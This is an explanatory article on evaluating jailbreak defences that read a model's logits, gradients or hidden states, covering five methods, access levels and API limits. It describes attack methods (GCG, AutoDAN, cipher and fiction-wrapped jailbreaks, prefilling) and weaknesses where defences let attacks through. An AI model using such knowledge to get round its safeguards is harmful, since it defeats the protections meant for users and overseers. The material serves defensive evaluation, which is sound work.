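# Evaluating jailbreak defences that need access to a model's logits, gradients or decoding

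## Jailbreaks, defences and levels of access to a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies that release these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content that this safety training should make it refuse. Safety training does not stop every jailbreak, so developers and researchers add further protections, called defences, around or inside the model.

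A black-box defence needs only the text going into the model and the text coming out. A white-box defence needs access to the model's internals: its raw scores for the next word, its gradients, its hidden states, or control over how it picks words. Most people can put a text filter in front of almost any model, but to test a white-box defence they need a model whose internals they can access. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed, so outsiders can reach them only through the developer's product or programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) and run the model themselves.

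### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: for a vocabulary of V tokens with logits z(1) to z(V), the probability of token i is

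p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Decoding is the step that then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture compares these methods on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues it with "the capital of France", unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel", and nucleus sampling gives something about stunning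 architecture. A temperature setting also divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. With T at 0.5, the toy probabilities above sharpen to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

After that, the program adds the chosen token to the text and the model starts again. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After the program adds "all", the model computes new probabilities, and "the" has the highest at 0.77. The program builds a whole answer by repeating this step until the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

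The finished answer shows only the token chosen at each step, but the alternatives can be informative during a jailbreak. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the next-token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, while it was under attack. "Sure" had by far the highest probability as the first word of the answer, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", the usual first words of a refusal, were still among the top candidates. A text filter would receive only "Sure", while a defence that can read the probabilities and influence the choice of token could also use the refusal candidates.

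### Hidden states and gradients

A model processes text through a stack of layers before producing logits. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's hidden state or, in many papers, its "activation". In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the hidden states from a layer in the middle of the model.

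A gradient is the list of slopes of a single number that depends on the model's calculations. This number is usually a loss, which measures how far the model is from producing some target output. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if one of the quantities that feed into it changed slightly. In the toy example, if the loss is minus the logarithm of the first token's probability, its slope is about −0.33 with respect to the first logit, +0.24 with respect to the second and +0.09 with respect to the third, so raising the first logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. The same calculation can be continued backwards through the layers to find the slopes for the parameters and for the vectors that represent the input tokens.

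Training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters, also called weights. An attacker can use gradients to find changes to a prompt that make a compliant answer more likely, and some jailbreak detectors flag a prompt by the pattern or size of its gradients. Both uses require running a backward calculation on the model's weights, which a customer typing into a chat window cannot do.

### What counts as a successful attack on a defended model

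*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, formalises the attacker's aim. The attacker has a harmful goal G and writes a prompt P. The model answers with a response R, which may vary between runs because of sampling. A judge, which can be a rule, another model or a person, takes R and G and returns true or false. The attacker wants the prompt most likely to produce "true". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, from prompt injection, where a third party plants text to turn the model against its user.

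A defence adds a checkpoint. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues it assesses the prompt, the response or the model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block", and a block replaces the answer with a stock refusal. An attack then succeeds only if both halves of a conjunction hold:

success = (the defence allows the exchange) AND (the judge finds the answer harmful)

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the defence allows and the model answers harmfully. It equals the chance that the defence allows an attempt multiplied by the chance that the answer is harmful given that the attempt was allowed. The second factor depends mostly on the model, so it is easy to credit the defence for a low success rate by mistake. Wang and colleagues ran 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with a detector called Prompt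 Guard in front of it. Prompt Guard let every attempt through, and 4.4% of them succeeded, the same rate as for the model with no defence.

A defence that changes the choice of tokens gives no verdict, so R has to mean the answer that the defended system gives. The first half of the conjunction is then always true, and the defence can affect only the second. Defences that monitor an answer as it appears raise a different problem, because they can block it halfway through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have a judge grade the model's complete answer but count an attack as stopped if their classifier flags it at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate, presumably because a user could have read much of the harmful text before the flag.

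### Levels of access

The quantities described above sort into four levels of access. Each includes everything in the rows before it.

| Level | What its holder can read or change | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts in, answers out | Any user of a chat product |
| Text with some token probabilities | Also the probabilities of a few likely tokens at each step | Customers of programming interfaces that return them |
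| Full logits with control of decoding | Also the score of every token, and the rule that picks the next one | Whoever runs the model |
| Full weights | Also hidden states, gradients and the parameters themselves | The developer; anyone, if the model is open-weight |

The last two levels of access usually come together, because a person who runs the weights on their own machine has both. They are still worth separating, since a developer could let outsiders control decoding without showing them the model's hidden states.

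*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, suggests a rough way to order levels of access, by how close each brings its holder to being able to rebuild the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), however, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any process on a model through an interface but not copy its parameters. For testing a defence, this would be nearly as good as downloading the weights. They also distinguish outside-the-box access, meaning access to documentation, code, training data and internal test results. An evaluator may need some of these just to learn that a filter exists.

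The usual colour labels for levels of access are inexact. Casper and colleagues call access to sampling probabilities "grey-box", while Nasr and colleagues classify an attacker who receives logits or probabilities as "blackbox (with logits)". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden activations under grey-box access and activations again under white-box access. None of these uses is wrong, but a reader can learn very little from "we had grey-box access" about whether a particular defence could have run, so it is safer to name the quantities that were available, such as logits or activations.

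### The defender's access and the attacker's access

Each of these levels can describe either the defender's access or the attacker's. Defender access is what the defence can see or change in the model, and attacker access is what the attacker can see or change. The two are set separately, and research treats them separately. For example, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how transparent the target model is to the attacker, and defences by whether they modify the protected model.

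The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has examples of two combinations. One of its attacks, GCG, uses the target model's gradients to work out a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The researchers computed these strings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and sent the same prompts to every defence. When the defence was Llama Guard, which reads only text, a white-box attacker faced a black-box defence. When it was GradSafe, which reads gradients, both sides had white-box access to the model. (The attack took no account of the defence in either case, which is a separate matter from access.)

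White-box defences on closed models cause evaluators the most trouble, because the developer can read the model's internals while attackers can only send prompts and see answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's hidden states, scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model, also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The design is attractive largely because it saves compute. The model has to compute its hidden states anyway, so reading them adds almost no work, whereas a separate language model would have to process all the traffic from scratch.

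Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment (scoring real traffic in the background) from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic also had red-teamers, people who try to break a system on purpose, attack it for an estimated 1,736 hours over roughly 198,000 attempts. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and none did so for all eight. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini.

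These are serious tests, and no outsider could have collected the traffic figures, but the developers were testing their own products. To repeat the work on the probe, a second team would need the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside bodies did attack versions of Anthropic's system, and the paper thanks the UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for doing so. But an attack through prompts tests the system as a whole, and when it fails, the attacker cannot easily tell whether the probe, the second classifier or the model's own training stopped it. Casper and colleagues make the general point that nobody can study input or output filters apart from the rest of the system with only black-box access. On the other hand, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that results from querying a system are faithful to how that system behaves in practice. Researchers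 who test a defence on some other model can study each part separately, but they have to argue that their findings carry over to the real product.

Outside evaluators mostly cannot choose their level of access to a model. Casper and colleagues found in early 2024 that developers did most of the evaluation of proprietary models in-house and gave outside auditors black-box access. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still describe outside evaluators as often able only to query the model, without seeing its activations, gradients or weights. They match black-box access to what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "best practice", and white-box access only to its category of "more innovative" processes. Evaluators also have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which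 the probe now guards.

The developer of a closed model is best placed to test a white-box defence on it, and everyone else has to work on models they can download. Wang and colleagues give this reason for running their benchmark on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. Xu and colleagues tested their decoding-time defence on five open models, each with about seven billion parameters.

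## How the defences work and what access each one needs

Before choosing a model to test on, an evaluator has to know which quantities a defence reads and which it changes. A method's name can be misleading. For example, one of the gradient-based detectors below never runs a backward pass. It is more reliable to follow a single prompt through the defence and record each quantity, the step that uses it, and the model it comes from.

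Four of the five defences covered here are detectors, which decide whether a prompt is an attack. The fifth, SafeDecoding, changes the answer without making that decision first. Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, treats jailbreak detection as a hypothesis test. A detector computes a number, called the test statistic, and compares it with a threshold to classify the prompt as either legitimate or an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. Chen points out that nobody can define these two hypotheses in exact mathematical terms, so a judge has to decide which is true in each case, and judges make mistakes. Computing the statistic may require access to the model's internals, while setting the threshold requires example prompts, and some detectors also need examples of attacks that already work.

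### SafeDecoding: changing the first two tokens

SafeDecoding relies on refusal words remaining among the model's top candidates for the next token during a jailbreak. It raises their probability by comparing the model with a more cautious copy of itself, which Xu and colleagues call the expert model.

To build its expert, SafeDecoding had the original model answer 36 harmful questions, from 18 categories of harm, twice each. GPT-4 picked out the clear refusals, which left at most 72 examples. The original model was then fine-tuned on these with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. This took under a minute per model. SafeDecoding used the model's own refusals because fine-tuning on other people's text tends to shift which words a model favours at the start of an answer, and the method needs the expert and the original model to agree on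 most of the sensible candidates. Dolphin, an uncensored model that rarely refuses anything, needed specially written instructions to produce refusals for training.

For each prompt, the original model and the expert model each rank the possible first tokens by probability. SafeDecoding takes the top k tokens from each ranking, where k is the smallest number that gives at least c shared tokens. Xu and colleagues set c = 5. Suppose the original model's ranking begins "Sure", "Here", "I", "Of", "Sorry", "As", and the expert's begins "I", "Sorry", "As", "It", "Sure", "Here". The top five tokens in each ranking have only "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" in common. The top six have five in common, so k is 6, and SafeDecoding chooses the first token from "Sure", "Here", "I", "Sorry" and "As".

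Each of these tokens then gets a new score, based on its probability p(x) in the original model and p′(x) in the expert:

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

With α = 0 the score is the original model's probability, p, and with α = 1 it is the expert's, p′. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which moves the score three times as far from p as p′ is. In an invented example, if "Sure" has p = 0.80 and p′ = 0.10, its score is 0.80 + 3 × (−0.70) = −1.30. If "I" has p = 0.05 and p′ = 0.60, its score is 0.05 + 3 × 0.55 = 1.70. On a harmless prompt the two models should give words similar probabilities, so the scores would stay close to the original probabilities.

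This formula often produces negative scores, which cannot be probabilities. At α = 3, a token's score is negative whenever its probability in the expert is less than two-thirds of its probability in the original model. Xu and colleagues state only that they normalise the scores to add up to one, but dividing each score by the total still leaves negative values. The two scores above add up to 0.40, and dividing them by 0.40 gives −3.25 and 4.25.

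One solution is to set negative scores to zero before dividing, so the program could never pick "Sure". Another is to put the scores through a softmax, which would give "Sure" a probability of about 0.05 if these were the only two tokens. Greedy decoding would pick "I" under either rule, but the choice of rule changes the defence when the program samples. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when nucleus sampling admitted more tokens, and they attribute this to the sampler still picking harmful tokens that the defence had made less likely. Their code is public, so an evaluator should look up the rule there and report it with the sampling settings.

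SafeDecoding does all this only for the first m = 2 tokens, then the original model continues alone with ordinary greedy decoding. The idea is that many jailbreaks work by getting the model to open with an agreeable phrase, so changing the opening should be enough. Using the formula for every token would be slow and could make the model too cautious with ordinary users. With two tokens, the average time per token rose by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

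The weakness is that nothing keeps the model refusing from the third token onwards. In 31 of 250 answers, or about one in eight, the model refused at first and then complied, though Xu and colleagues call these instances rare.

Deploying the expert alone would be simpler, but the expert also refuses many harmless requests. On MT-Bench, which rates instruction following out of ten, Vicuna scored 6.70 with no defence, 6.63 with SafeDecoding and 3.46 when the expert answered alone.

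SafeDecoding needs ranked probabilities from two models and the ability to override the choice of token. It does not strictly need every logit. Six tokens from each model were enough in the example above, but the lists might have to be much longer if the two models rank tokens very differently for a prompt, and no fixed length is certain to be enough. The models also need the same vocabulary so that the program can match tokens between the lists. Fine-tuning a copy of the original model guarantees this. Xu and colleagues also trained a "universal" expert from Vicuna and used it with Llama 2 and Guanaco, with similar results, though all three models come from the Llama family. Training the expert requires gradients, but only once, before any user's prompt arrives.

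### SPD: reading how sure the model is

Single-pass Detection (SPD) uses token probabilities to decide whether to block a prompt, and does not change how the model chooses its words. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a successful jailbreak makes a model less certain about how to begin its response. One or two candidates for the first token usually take almost all of the probability when the prompt is harmless, but under an attack more candidates have a sizeable share and the logits shift downwards.

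At each of the first five positions of the answer, SPD takes the 50 most probable tokens and records the negative logarithm of each probability. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the recorded values are 0.05 and 3.51. If they have 0.40 and 0.25, the values are 0.92 and 1.39. The resulting 250 numbers go to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled points. The classifier receives only these numbers, not the tokens they belong to, so "Sure" at 0.95 and "Sorry" at 0.95 are both entered as 0.05.

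Although SPD keeps only 50 values per position, it needs the logits of the whole vocabulary to compute them, since the softmax divides by a sum over every token. Candogan and colleagues also describe a reduced version for closed models that return only the top five tokens. It covers 25 positions and calculates the probabilities from those five tokens alone, which loses information. For example, if the top five have true probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.50, rescaling them to add up to one doubles each probability and overstates the model's confidence.

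The "single pass" in the name also needs checking. Candogan and colleagues count the procedure as one forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to logits, and report an average of 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama 2. But a model writes one token at a time, so five positions would normally take five runs. An evaluator comparing speeds should check in the released code how it obtains the later positions. Writing five tokens still takes little compute, but a detector that has to do so is checking the start of the model's response as well as the prompt.

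SPD's training data may be harder to get than its logits. For Llama 2, the training set had 400 harmless prompts and 200 attacks that had already succeeded against the model. Half of the attacks came from GCG and half from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Setting up SPD therefore requires many successful attacks on each new model, although the researchers used as few as 15 for GPT-4. The training set contains no harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a positive verdict means that a prompt resembles successful attacks, not necessarily that it is harmful. On test attacks of the same types, SPD caught 99.8% on Llama 2 and 93.7% on Vicuna.

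### GradSafe: comparing parameter gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detects unsafe prompts by looking at how the model's parameters would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely answer. It adds "Sure" to the prompt as the model's answer, computes the loss for the pair, and backpropagates to get the gradient for the parameters. In certain parts of the model, the gradients for unsafe prompts point in similar directions, while those for safe prompts point elsewhere.

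The comparison uses cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (1, 2) has a similarity of 1 with (2, 4), 0 with (2, −1) and −1 with (−1, −2). The similarity depends only on direction, so a prompt does not score higher just because its gradients are large.

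GradSafe needs four reference prompts for setup, two safe and two unsafe. A language model's parameters are arranged in large matrices, so their gradients are too. Xie and colleagues split each gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each slice, they average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts, then calculate how similar each of the four prompts' gradients is to that average. They call a slice safety-critical if the average similarity for the unsafe prompts exceeds the average for the safe prompts by more than 1. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns meet this threshold, or roughly 200,000 slices in total.

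That cut-off is stricter than it looks, because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. In every slice that passes, the safe prompts must therefore point away from the reference on average. However, the procedure compares the two unsafe prompts with their own average, which guarantees them some similarity. Two gradients of equal length at right angles have a similarity of 0 with each other, but each has a similarity of 0.71 with their average. Four prompts is also a very small sample, so an evaluator could repeat the set-up with other groups of four to see whether GradSafe selects much the same slices and gives similar scores.

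GradSafe attaches "Sure" to a new prompt, computes the gradients, measures their similarity to the reference in each safety-critical slice, and averages the results. Xie and colleagues classify a prompt as unsafe if this average is above 0.25. A variant, GradSafe-Adapt, trains a simple weighted classifier on the similarities, which requires labelled prompts from the setting where it will run.

GradSafe generates no text, so it does not need control of decoding, but it does need a backward pass for every prompt. A full set of gradients has one number per parameter. At two bytes each, the gradients for a model with seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. An implementation can save memory by discarding unneeded slices as it computes them.

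An evaluator should also record which model supplies the gradients, because it need not be the model that answers the prompt. Xie and colleagues ran GradSafe on Llama 2 as a general detector of unsafe prompts and compared it with content-moderation services such as OpenAI's. An operator could therefore run GradSafe on Llama 2 in front of a closed model, using only the prompt text. GradSafe would then be a black-box defence with respect to the closed model. A test of that arrangement could show whether Llama 2's gradients are a good filter, but it would provide no information about the closed model's gradients.

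### Gradient Cuff: estimating a gradient without computing one

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, measure how much a small disturbance to the prompt changes the model's chance of refusing. They define the refusal loss of a prompt x as one minus the probability of a refusal, and estimate it by sampling N = 10 answers:

f(x) = 1 − (number of answers that refuse) / N

The first part of the defence is a refusal check, which blocks the prompt if at least six of the ten answers are refusals (f(x) below 0.5). A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

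Prompts that pass go on to a gradient check. When Hu and colleagues plotted the refusal loss around different prompts, it was steeper around malicious prompts than around harmless ones, so they block a prompt if the slope is too large. They cannot get this slope from a backward calculation, because counting stock phrases is an all-or-nothing operation with no useful gradient. They estimate it from the outside instead. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. The program draws a random vector u, multiplies it by a small number μ = 0.02, and adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt. It then generates ten new answers and sees how far f has moved. After doing this for P = 10 random vectors, it combines the results:

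g(x) = sum over i = 1 to P of [f(e + μu(i)) − f(e)] / μ × u(i)

Here e stands for the prompt's original embeddings, and the length of g(x) is the test statistic. Suppose two of the ten original answers are refusals, so f is 0.8, and five of the ten answers after the first disturbance are refusals, so f is 0.5. The fraction in the formula is then (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.02 = −15, which is the first random vector's weight in the sum.

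Gradient Cuff needs a model that accepts altered embeddings but, despite its name, does not need backpropagation. A customer who can only send text cannot supply altered embeddings, because they generally do not correspond to any real token. Hu and colleagues call their setting white-box for this reason and note that the developer of a closed model could also run the method. The defence needs only the text of the final answers, not logits or hidden states from the later layers.

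With ten answers per estimate, chance has a large effect on the result. One answer more or less changes f by 0.1 and the fraction by 5. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, two batches of ten answers to the same prompt will typically differ by about 0.22, which makes the fraction about 11 even with no disturbance. If the model never refuses a prompt, disturbed or not, the fraction is always zero. The gradient check may therefore partly measure how undecided the model is, rather than how steep the refusal loss is. This does not necessarily make it a worse detector. Hu and colleagues prove that the estimate improves with larger N and P. An evaluator can find out how much the disturbance contributes by running the gradient check with resampling alone.

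The gradient check catches attacks that the refusal check misses. On Vicuna, the refusal check alone stopped 29.6% of attacks, and the two together stopped 74.3%. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that it blocks at most a fixed share of a collection of harmless prompts, 5% in their main experiments. Unlike SPD, Gradient Cuff needs no examples of attacks.

Most of the computation it needs goes into generating answers, up to N × (P + 1) = 110 for a prompt that reaches the gradient check. A computer can generate many answers in parallel, and Hu and colleagues found that ten times as many queries could take only 1.3 times as long, but this requires spare hardware capacity.

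"Gradient-based" can also refer to defences that use gradients with respect to the prompt. Chen describes a 2025 method that takes the gradient of a loss for an agreeable answer with respect to each prompt token. This needs a backward pass, as GradSafe does, but GradSafe takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters.

### TrajGuard: watching hidden states while the model writes

An evaluator can run TrajGuard on the same models as logit and gradient methods, though it is neither, and papers often compare these kinds of defence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrajGuard* that a jailbreak prompt can look harmless but the answer it produces cannot. In their measurements, the hidden states of jailbreak prompts lay among those of harmless prompts, then moved towards a region typical of malicious requests as the model wrote its answer.

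Setting up TrajGuard takes 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. Liu and colleagues run them through the model, choose the eight layers where jailbreaks stand out most, and record each group's average position and spread at each of those layers. The defence then runs for each token the model writes.

1. At each of the eight layers, it measures how far the new hidden state is from the harmless group and from the malicious group, and subtracts the second distance from the first. A positive result means that the state is closer to the malicious group.
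2. It averages these differences over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers. It blends the result with the score from the previous token, so that one odd word has little effect.
3. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer and shows the prompt and the partial answer to a judge, which by default is the protected model itself with new instructions.
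4. If the judge finds the text unsafe, the answer ends there. If not, TrajGuard resets the score and lets the model continue.

The distances are Mahalanobis distances, which account for each group's spread. In one dimension, the distance is the squared gap to the group's average, divided by the group's variance. If the harmless group has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the malicious group has an average of 4 and a variance of 4, then a state at 2 is equally far from both averages. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4 from the harmless group but only 1 from the malicious one, because the harmless group is more tightly packed. The difference of +3 counts towards an alarm.

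Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of attack on four open-weight models and report an average defence rate of 95%. That figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. On average, about 65% of attacks succeeded without a defence and about 5% with TrajGuard. TrajGuard was less effective against attacks that hide the request in a cipher, cutting their success rate from about 29% to 14%. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filtered the prompts, made no difference to the cipher attacks on any of the four models. These results fit the idea that the request's meaning becomes easier to detect once the model starts to write.

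TrajGuard's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1.5%, but on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, 1.5 percentage points is the increase over the undefended model. Vicuna had a rate of 37% on these prompts without any defence. Much of TrajGuard's accuracy depends on the judge, since false positives on the harmless test prompts rose by 18.4 points without it. The judge ran for about 6% of ordinary instructions, but was called 47 times per 100 prompts on XSTest. By default the judge is the protected model, so TrajGuard could perform differently on two models with equally informative hidden states. The defence added 5.2 milliseconds per token.

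TrajGuard stopped the answer after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but took about 86 for DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction. An evaluator should record whether the product holds those tokens back or shows them to the user immediately.

Liu and colleagues write that TrajGuard is restricted to open-weight models for now because it needs the hidden states. This restriction applies to outsiders. A developer could run TrajGuard on its own closed model, as Anthropic does with its probe.

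### What changes when a model reasons before it answers

The main experiments in all five papers use models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and many products hide it from the user. An evaluator with a reasoning model's weights could run any of the five defences on it, but some of the defences' assumptions might not hold. The problems described here follow from how the defences work, and experiments would be needed to find out how serious they are.

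SafeDecoding depends on a refusal appearing in the first tokens. On a reasoning model, the two tokens it steers would be the start of the trace, and even a model that is going to refuse may start its trace with something like "Okay, the user". If the expert model is trained on refusals without traces, it may push the model to skip the trace. If its training examples include traces, the expert and the original model may predict the same first two tokens, and SafeDecoding would change almost nothing. An evaluator could instead apply the formula to the first two tokens after the trace. But the model may already have written several pages leading to a compliant answer, and even without a trace, steering two tokens was not enough in one answer in eight.

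SPD has a similar problem. If a reasoning model opens nearly every trace with the same few words, its predictions at the first five positions will be confident for harmless prompts and attacks alike, so the classifier will have little information to tell them apart. Using the first five positions of the answer instead might help, but SPD would then have to wait for the whole trace, which would reduce its main advantage, speed.

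GradSafe can still compute a gradient for "Sure" even if the model would never begin that way, but it is less clear what the gradient would mean. A reasoning model is unlikely to produce "Sure" directly after the prompt, whether or not the request is safe, so the gradients may partly reflect the missing reasoning trace. The evaluator could instead insert an empty trace before "Sure". Either way, the evaluator would have to select the safety-critical slices again and choose a new threshold.

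Gradient Cuff looks for refusal phrases anywhere in the text, and a trace may contain "I cannot" even when the model goes on to answer the request. The program should therefore search only the final answer. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to finish each trace before answering. At 1,000 tokens per trace, 110 answers would need 110,000 tokens of reasoning for a single prompt.

TrajGuard depends least on the opening, since it monitors everything the model writes. However, a model may discuss a harmful request in some detail before refusing it, and its hidden states could move towards the malicious group during that discussion, causing more calls to the judge and more false positives. The evaluator also has to decide whether a trace with harmful details counts as a failure when the user sees only a refusal. If the product hides the trace, the answer may be all that matters,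 but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read both.

### Minimum access for each method

The table lists what each defence needs while running, except for the last row, which lists what each needs for set-up. The entries apply to the standard version of each method and, for GradSafe, to the case where the gradients come from the protected model.

| | SafeDecoding | SPD | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff | TrajGuard |
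|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top few token probabilities | Yes, from both models | Enough only for the reduced version | No | No | No |
| Full logits | Not always, but no shorter list is certain to be enough | Yes | Only to compute the loss for "Sure" | No | No |
| Control of the next token | Yes, for the first two tokens | No | No | No | Only to pause or stop the answer |
| Input embeddings | No | No | No | Yes, and the model must accept altered ones | No |
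| Parameter gradients | No | No | Yes, for every prompt | No | No |
| Hidden states | No | No | No | No | Yes, from eight layers at every token |
| Second model with the same vocabulary | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Needed once, for set-up | Fine-tuning on up to 72 refusals | Harmless prompts, and attacks that worked on this model | Two safe and two unsafe prompts, with their gradients | Harmless prompts to set the threshold | Hidden states for 18,000 instructions |

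## Why the tests fall on open-weight models, and what closed models still allow

Most tests of white-box defences use open-weight models because outsiders cannot access the internals of closed ones. Wang and colleagues ran their whole benchmark on "open-source LLMs" because "intra-processing guardrails are available to protect white-box LLMs". They use "intra-processing guardrails" to mean defences that read a model's gradients or hidden states while it runs.

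Testing on open-weight models also affects defences that don't need access to a model's internals. Of the nine defences in the benchmark, only GradSafe and Gradient Cuff use the protected model's internals. The other seven work on text and could have run in front of a closed model. But a fair comparison needs the same model behind every defence, so the benchmark has no closed-model results.

How well results from open-weight models carry over to closed models depends on what the defence reads. Prompt Guard reads only the prompt, so it classifies a given prompt the same way whichever model it protects, and its pass rate on a fixed set of attacks carries over to a closed model. Its attack success rate does not, because that also depends on the model. For a filter that reads answers, even the pass rate may change, because a closed model's harmful answers may differ from the filter's training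 examples.

Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, could include closed models because they chose only defences that work on text. They tested eight open models and two closed ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, against four attacks with 500 samples each. They ran each model without a defence and with each of three defences: safety instructions in the prompt, Llama Guard, and SmoothLLM, which randomly alters the prompt. Decoding settings still differed between models, because they could limit sampling to the 50 most probable tokens on the open models but not on the GPT models.

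### What the commercial interfaces expose

Token probabilities are the internal signal that customers can most often get, though mainly from older models. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, users of its chat interface can request log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user writes that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since the first, o1-preview, in 2024.

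Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows customers of its cloud platform, Vertex AI, how to print each chosen token alongside the alternatives. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports that this works with Gemini 2.5 Flash and not with the two newer models. Another user, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no fields for log-probabilities in Google's newer interface. Claude models did not offer log-probabilities in 2024, so Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had to leave Claude out of one experiment in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*.

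Forum posts can be wrong or out of date, and support can change with little notice, so an evaluator should send a trial request to the exact model and interface before designing a test around log-probabilities.

Customers have even less control over decoding. OpenAI's interface has a setting called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by exp(b), so a bias of 5 multiplies them by about 148, and a bias of 100 practically forces the token. However, the bias applies to the whole answer, so a customer who used it to raise the odds of "Sorry" and "cannot" would raise them in every sentence, whereas SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens. *openai chat completions*, a set of unofficial notes, lists logit bias as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models, so support for this setting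 also needs to be checked with a trial request.

A customer could get round the problem by choosing the first two tokens separately and asking the model to continue from them. This requires prefilling, or writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique and called it a "unique ability" of Claude users. By June 2026, a user in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* was quoting an error message for a request rejected because the model did not support prefilling. Even when prefilling worked, SafeDecoding also needed the probabilities for choosing the tokens, which Claude did not return.

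The same restriction applies to reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, the interface rejects a request if the customer has edited, reordered or partly removed the model's earlier reasoning. An outsider therefore cannot rewrite the start of a trace and ask the model to carry on from there.

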